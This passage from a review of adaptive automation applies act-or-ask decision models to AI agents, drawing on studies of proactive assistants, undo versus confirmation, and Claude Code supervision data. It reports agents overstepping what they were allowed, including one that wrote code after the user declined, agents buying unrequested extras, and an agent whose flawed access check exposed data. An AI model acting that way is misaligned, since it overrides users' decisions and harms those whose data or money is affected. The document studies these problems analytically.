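Physiological measures have not settled such disagreements. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery to compare two brain measures with freeze-probe scores. An EEG engagement index predicted awareness even after controlling for workload, task difficulty and performance. A measure of blood oxygen in the brain did not correlate with awareness, though its variability predicted performance. The engagement index is the type of signal that triggered Bailey's shifts. If it partly reflects awareness, a system that uses it may be responding to something other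 than workload.

Some awareness tests also favour one arrangement by design, like the Army's question about which tasks had been automated.

### What the 2025 meta-analysis adds

Combining many small experiments can make up for their lack of power. *Teaming with Technology* pools 35 studies published between 2000 and 2025 and gives these average effects in standard deviations, where positive values favour automation that changes during use:

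| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload (positive means lower) | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider, but not stated |

These averages can't show whether the system or the user should start a control shift, because Johnson counted both arrangements as adaptive and compared them with fixed automation or manual work. An average of 0.35 could come from equal numbers of system-initiated studies at 0.60 and user-initiated studies at 0.10, or from the reverse. Johnson recorded which type each study used but doesn't report separate averages. Johnson also gives no figures for the ranking of triggers, which puts the operator's state first and performance last.

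Johnson's results are hard to trust, even as evidence that changing automation beats fixed automation. Johnson does not list the 35 studies, and the reference list has only 22 entries, including books and reviews. Two studies that Johnson cites for their workload results are missing from it. One entry gives Kaber and Endsley's 2004 experiment the title of their 1999 paper. Johnson also cites Sauer's AutoCAMS comparison among the performance results, although the inclusion rules required a fixed or manual control condition and all three of Sauer's groups had variable automation.

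The three confidence intervals have exactly the same width, which would be a surprising coincidence, since different sets of studies measured the outcomes. Johnson promises the standard measures of how much results vary between studies but doesn't report them. Until the underlying effect sizes are public, the pooled figures deserve little more weight than a narrative review. The same applies to the conclusions about trust and transparency, which are plausible but need support from individual experiments.

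### An experiment that would settle more

In a better experiment, one team would tune an adaptive system's trigger on pilot participants, and another would do the same for an adaptable system's manual switch, including how long each period of automation lasts. They would then fix both designs and add a deliberately crude version of each. The main comparison would be between the tuned trigger and the tuned switch. The crude versions would show how much of the usual difference between adaptive and adaptable automation comes from how well each is designed. If replacing a slow switch with a quick one changes performance more than having the system initiate shifts instead of the operator, designers should work on the switch first.

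Every participant would train until their scores levelled off and then work under all four arrangements, in varying order. They would also do one session on a schedule that another person's trigger had produced, one on a schedule that another person had chosen, and one at a constant level that matched the average. That makes seven sessions after training, about as many as Montgomery's students completed. If scores under two arrangements correlate at 0.5, about 90 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between them. The same comparison with separate groups would take about 350 people in total.

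The researchers would choose one performance score and one workload rating in advance as the main outcomes, and decide what difference would be too small to matter. They would score mode awareness separately from awareness of the wider situation. They would also pay participants partly by results, using a rule that doesn't favour manual work, to give them a reason to use the automation sensibly.

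Rare failures have to be tested by comparing separate groups, because each participant can be surprised by a first failure only once. In an eighth session, half the participants could work with the good trigger and half with the good switch, and the automation would fail once without warning. With 45 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. A smaller difference in how well people recover could still matter a great deal in an aircraft, and detecting it would take several laboratories running the same test.

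## When should an AI agent act, and when should it ask?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model and software tools to carry out tasks such as editing files, sending emails or buying tickets. Its user faces much the same problem as an operator of adaptive automation. An agent that asks before every step keeps interrupting the user's other work, but one that never asks may do something the user didn't want.

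In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) proposed calculating from probabilities whether an agent should act or ask. The paper's example is LookOut, a Microsoft Research assistant for the Outlook email program. When someone opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something in response. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for them to check. Users could also start LookOut by clicking an icon, so it was a mixed-initiative system.

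### Comparing the three options

Each option has one value if the user wants the action and another if not. The system weights the two values by their probabilities and picks the option with the highest total. Here is an example with invented values, where p is the probability that the user wants the action:

| Option | Value if wanted | Value if not wanted | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | p |
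| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1p |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.6p |

Doing nothing has some value even if the user wants the action, because they can still do it themselves. With these values, the system should do nothing when p is below about 0.29, ask when p is between 0.29 and 0.78, and act when p is above 0.78.

If an unwanted action does real harm and is worth −2 instead of 0, the expected value of acting becomes 3p − 2, and the threshold for acting rises to about 0.93. The threshold for asking stays at 0.29 because asking does no such harm.

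A question is more disruptive when the user is busy. If this lowers the value of asking by 0.2 in both columns, asking is never the best option in the original example, and the system should switch from doing nothing to acting when p passes 0.56. But if an unwanted action is worth −2, asking is still best when p is between about 0.57 and 0.86. A system should therefore interrupt a busy person mainly to ask about actions that could do damage.

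Horvitz also let the values change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting. The threshold drops when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if the system does nothing. LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly.

Several features of LookOut reduced the harm from wrong guesses. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. If the user didn't answer its question, it waited and then withdrew, waiting longer when the user was more likely to want help. It also delayed its offers after long emails, because Horvitz had found that people spent more time on these before they were ready for the calendar. The paper explains how to choose between acting and asking, but it doesn't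 compare LookOut with a simpler assistant, so it provides no evidence that this approach helped people work better.

### Programming assistants that offer help unasked

Two more recent experiments did make such a comparison. In *Need Help?* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues had 65 students write programs for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and for 20 minutes with one that also made suggestions without being asked. The students completed 12% to 18% more of the work with the second assistant.

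The students were divided into three groups, each with a different version of the proactive assistant. One version waited 5 seconds between suggestions instead of 20 and displayed as many as five at a time instead of three. Students with this version still got more done than they did with the ordinary assistant, but the share who preferred it to the ordinary one was half as large.

The gain in productivity may have little to do with who took the initiative. The proactive assistant could see students' code, but students had to paste their code into the ordinary assistant. An assistant that could see the code but waited for a request might have done just as well.

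*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating the two. Eighteen programmers each used three versions of an AI agent. The first responded only to requests and to comments in the code. The second also sent messages and edited the code on its own initiative. The third did the same, but a moving cursor showed where it was working, and people could attach conversations to particular lines of code.

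| Measure | On request | Unasked | Unasked, with cursor and attached conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to interpret a response | 34.5 s | 19.8 s | 18.7 s |
| Disruption (1 to 7) | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Awareness of what the agent was doing (1 to 7) | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |

Participants felt more efficient with the proactive versions, but they did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The times in the table leave out suggestions that people ignored. Pu and colleagues conclude that the cursor and attached conversations reduced disruption, but the ratings for the two proactive versions did not differ significantly.

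The programmers took up 53% of the agent's 398 unrequested interventions, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive. If taking up an intervention means the programmer wanted the help, the agent was right about half the time. In the example above, a probability of 0.53 would justify an offer but not an unrequested edit. Even an offer doesn't help if the agent ignores the answer. One participant declined the agent's offer to write a line of code, and the agent wrote it anyway.

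Timing made a large difference. People often welcomed help just after running their program, when they had finished a step and had a result to discuss. Debugging accounted for 26% of all interactions but only 7% of disruptions. The agent did worse when it assumed that a programmer who paused had attention to spare, because people who stopped typing were often thinking hard. Chen's assistant also made suggestions after five seconds of inactivity. Anyone designing a workload trigger for office work will face this problem, since a pause in typing doesn't show whether a person is deep in thought or has nothing to do.

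### Doing the task for people or with them

Agents also differ in how much they do once someone has asked for help. Khurana, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me*, compared two assistants for Google Sheets, a spreadsheet program, and Figma, a design program. One tried to do the whole task from a written request. The other gave illustrated instructions and offered to automate the simple steps, and users could correct its reading of their request before it did anything. Twenty people tried both:

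| Measure | Whole task, Sheets | Step by step, Sheets | Whole task, Figma | Step by step, Figma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed | 35% | 88.5% | 20% | 55% |
| Accuracy of the completed part | 12% | 82% | 5% | 40% |

Most participants also felt more in control with the step-by-step assistant. They made 89 trial-and-error attempts with it and 192 with the fully automatic one, where they spent much of their effort undoing mistakes.

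These results mostly show what happens when full automation works badly. Khurana and colleagues set up the automatic assistant to attempt the whole task every time, even though it could choose only from a limited set of prepared functions. It sometimes coloured an entire spreadsheet when the user wanted to highlight a few values. The researchers wanted its errors to resemble those of real assistants at the time, but no participant finished a task with it. A more capable agent could reverse the result for people who just want the task done. Six of the 20 participants already preferred the automatic assistant, mainly because they expected it to save time.

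The experiment is better evidence about how people recover from an assistant's mistakes. When the step-by-step assistant made a mistake, people knew which step had gone wrong, but when the automatic assistant made one, they first had to work out what it had done, as operators do after an automation surprise.

### Undo instead of permission

If people can easily reverse an action, the agent could skip the question and offer an undo button. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) tested this with a system that recognises medicines and records when someone takes them. Participants used empty containers or placebos to act out taking a medicine on time, responding to a reminder about a late dose, and picking up the wrong medicine.

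You and Zhou recruited 53 people, of whom 32 tried all three versions of the system. The ratings run from 1 to 5, and the ones for control come from the 27 people who answered all the relevant questions:

| | Confirm first | Automatic with undo | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the recognition | The user | The user | The system |
| Who approves the record | The user | No one | No one |
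| Can the user undo it? | Corrects it beforehand | Yes | No |
| People who ranked it first | 12 | 17 | 3 |
| Satisfaction | 4.06 | 4.31 | 3.22 |
| Safety and reassurance | 4.22 | 4.09 | 3.22 |
| Control | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.14 |
| Interruption | 3.06 | 3.31 | 2.62 |

People clearly liked the fully automatic version least, although it interrupted them least. None of these ratings differed significantly between confirming first and undoing afterwards. An undo button therefore seems about as acceptable as a request for permission, at least for a routine record.

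It is less clear what people disliked about full automation, because that version both started by itself and had no undo button, and either could have lowered its ratings. Testing a version that started by itself but let people undo the record would have separated the two effects. The low score for control was partly inevitable, because the questionnaire included questions about whether people could confirm decisions and undo actions, which the fully automatic version didn't allow.

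In interviews with 11 older participants, however, five preferred full automation, and several of them said that poor memory, weak eyesight or shaky hands made repeated confirmation difficult. Three preferred to confirm each record, mostly because they worried about where their data went. Even those who liked full automation generally wanted the system to ask about unusual events, such as a change of prescription.

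The study measured people's opinions of the system but not how many wrong records they caught. An undo button works like a veto after the fact, so it helps only if someone notices the mistake. If the system wrongly records that a person has taken a pill and nobody notices, that person may miss a dose.

### How people supervise agents in daily use

Laboratory sessions are too short to show how supervision changes with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides data on this change for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings.

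New users let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, stops to ask or is interrupted.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. In the terms of the earlier experiments, they move from a consent design to something like a veto design. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how carefully people watch. Someone who approves every step has less reason to interrupt because they can correct the agent at the next prompt. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, and people who disliked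 working with it may have stopped using it before they became experienced.

Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and only 11% of its stops were to get approval for an action. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). Much of the exchange between people and agents is therefore about how to do the task rather than whether the agent has permission.

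Privacy rules kept researchers from reading the sessions, so Anthropic had Claude classify them. The reasons are therefore less certain than the counts of approvals and interruptions. The data also come from one company's products, and programmers can test an agent's work more easily than most people can.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) used interviews and a survey of software practitioners, and found that how closely people watched an agent depended on how risky the task seemed, how much they trusted the agent, time and fatigue. They also cared whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened.

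### When approval becomes a habit

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If 97% of the requested actions are safe and useful, a perfectly careful user would approve requests at the same rate, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

In a more revealing test with 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

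The testers risked less than ordinary users because they worked in a test environment and not on their own projects. The drop during the session may have more than one cause, since testers who clicked through requests quickly would have reached the fiftieth request sooner. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the test when it replaced most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that constant requests wear people down, but wanted more independent evidence that the automated check was safe.

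Habitual approval undermines the usual argument for asking. In the example where an unwanted action is worth −2, a question about an unwanted action was worth 0.7 because the user always said no. If users refuse only a share c of unwanted actions, the question is worth

0.7c − 2(1 − c) = 2.7c − 2.

With c at 13.6%, that is about −1.6, almost as bad as acting without asking. Asking is then never the best option, whatever the probability that the user wants the action. The system should act if that probability is above about 0.81 and do nothing if it is lower. Asking would be the best option at some probabilities only if users refused at least 31% of unwanted actions.

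People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single actions. Some of this gap must be because plans need changes more often. But people can also see from a plan what the agent is trying to achieve, which may not be clear from a single command, and they usually see the plan before they have turned to other work. Approving a plan is similar to choosing a play in Playbook, where one decision covers many later control shifts.

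### What carries over from machines

Researchers who study operators would recognize much of this. Deciding takes effort, as it did for Bailey's students with the space bar. Kirlik's autopilot model also applies when a task is so short that explaining it to an agent takes longer than doing it. People approve an agent's proposals without examining them, much as Olson and Sarter's pilots missed conflicts in the actions they approved. They also lose track of what the agent is doing when it acts on its own initiative, as the awareness ratings in Pu's experiment suggest.

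A greater difference is that AI agents do open-ended tasks. LookOut had one job, and MATB automation can take over only a few fixed tasks. An agent can choose from far more actions, and the user's request seldom specifies which ones are acceptable. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures, uses the term "boundary violation" for cases where an agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated. For example, someone who asks an agent to book a trip may not want it to buy insurance too.

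Users can set some limits in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants made rules for kinds of action such as buying extras, deleting old records and reading private messages. For each kind, they could tell the agent to go ahead, ask first or never do it. Such rules save the user from answering the same question repeatedly, but they can't fully express what the user wants. For example, an agent with general permission to delete files should not delete any when its task is to rename them. *Let the Agent Do It?* therefore recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

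### Longer delays and actions that can't be undone

An operator who is steering by hand usually sees a mistake within seconds. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes. During a turn that long, the user may be in a meeting by the time the agent has a question. The main drawback of asking is then the time the agent spends waiting, so it should ask what it can at the start and continue with other parts of the task while it waits for an answer.

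Mistakes can also stay hidden long after the agent has finished. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes Lovable, a service that builds apps from written descriptions. Its agent wrote an access check that let in the people it should have kept out, and the error reached more than 170 apps before anyone noticed. Undoing the change would not have helped the people whose data was already exposed.

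Anthropic classified only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled agent actions as irreversible; sending an email to a customer is one example. A single task can take many steps, though. If irreversible actions were spread randomly, 55% of 100-step tasks would contain at least one. But they are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so many long tasks contain none and others contain several.

This makes it practical for agents to ask only about the few steps that matter. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that works this way. By default, its agents can edit files in the user's project without asking, but they need approval to write files elsewhere, where a change could alter the agent's own permissions. They must also ask before submitting a computing job, even if the user has turned off approval for routine commands. Each request is more likely to get the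 user's attention when there are fewer of them, though the platform's designers don't report whether this happens.

An agent can also avoid choosing between acting and asking by doing everything except the final step. It can write an email and leave it as a draft, much as LookOut filled in an appointment and let the user save it. The user then reviews the actual result instead of a description of what the agent intends to do.

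### Judging its own uncertainty

Horvitz's rule works only if the estimated probability that the user wants the action is about right. LookOut's estimate came from a classifier trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. The classifier kept learning from whether the user then opened the calendar. An agent with an open-ended task has to judge whether the user would want an action that may never have come up.

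An overconfident agent may act when it would do better to ask. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that the user wants an action, but users want such actions only 80% of the time. If an unwanted action is worth −2, the agent will act, because 95% is above the 93% threshold for acting. The true expected value of acting is 0.4, while asking a user who reads the question would have been worth 0.78.

The agent also has to recognise what it is unsure about. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test for AI models, gives the model an instruction and a proposed action, and has it choose whether to act, ask for permission, request missing information, or refuse. Horvitz's single "ask" covers both asking for permission and requesting information. If an agent is told to send a file to Anna and there are two people with that name, it needs to find out which one is meant, and permission to send the file won't help. Once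 it knows, it may still need permission if the file is confidential.

Claude asks more often on complex tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments and that some of its questions may be unnecessary. Counting questions can't show whether they were needed or well timed, so a better check would be to have users review the actions an agent took without asking, and compare the share they wanted with how confident the agent had been.
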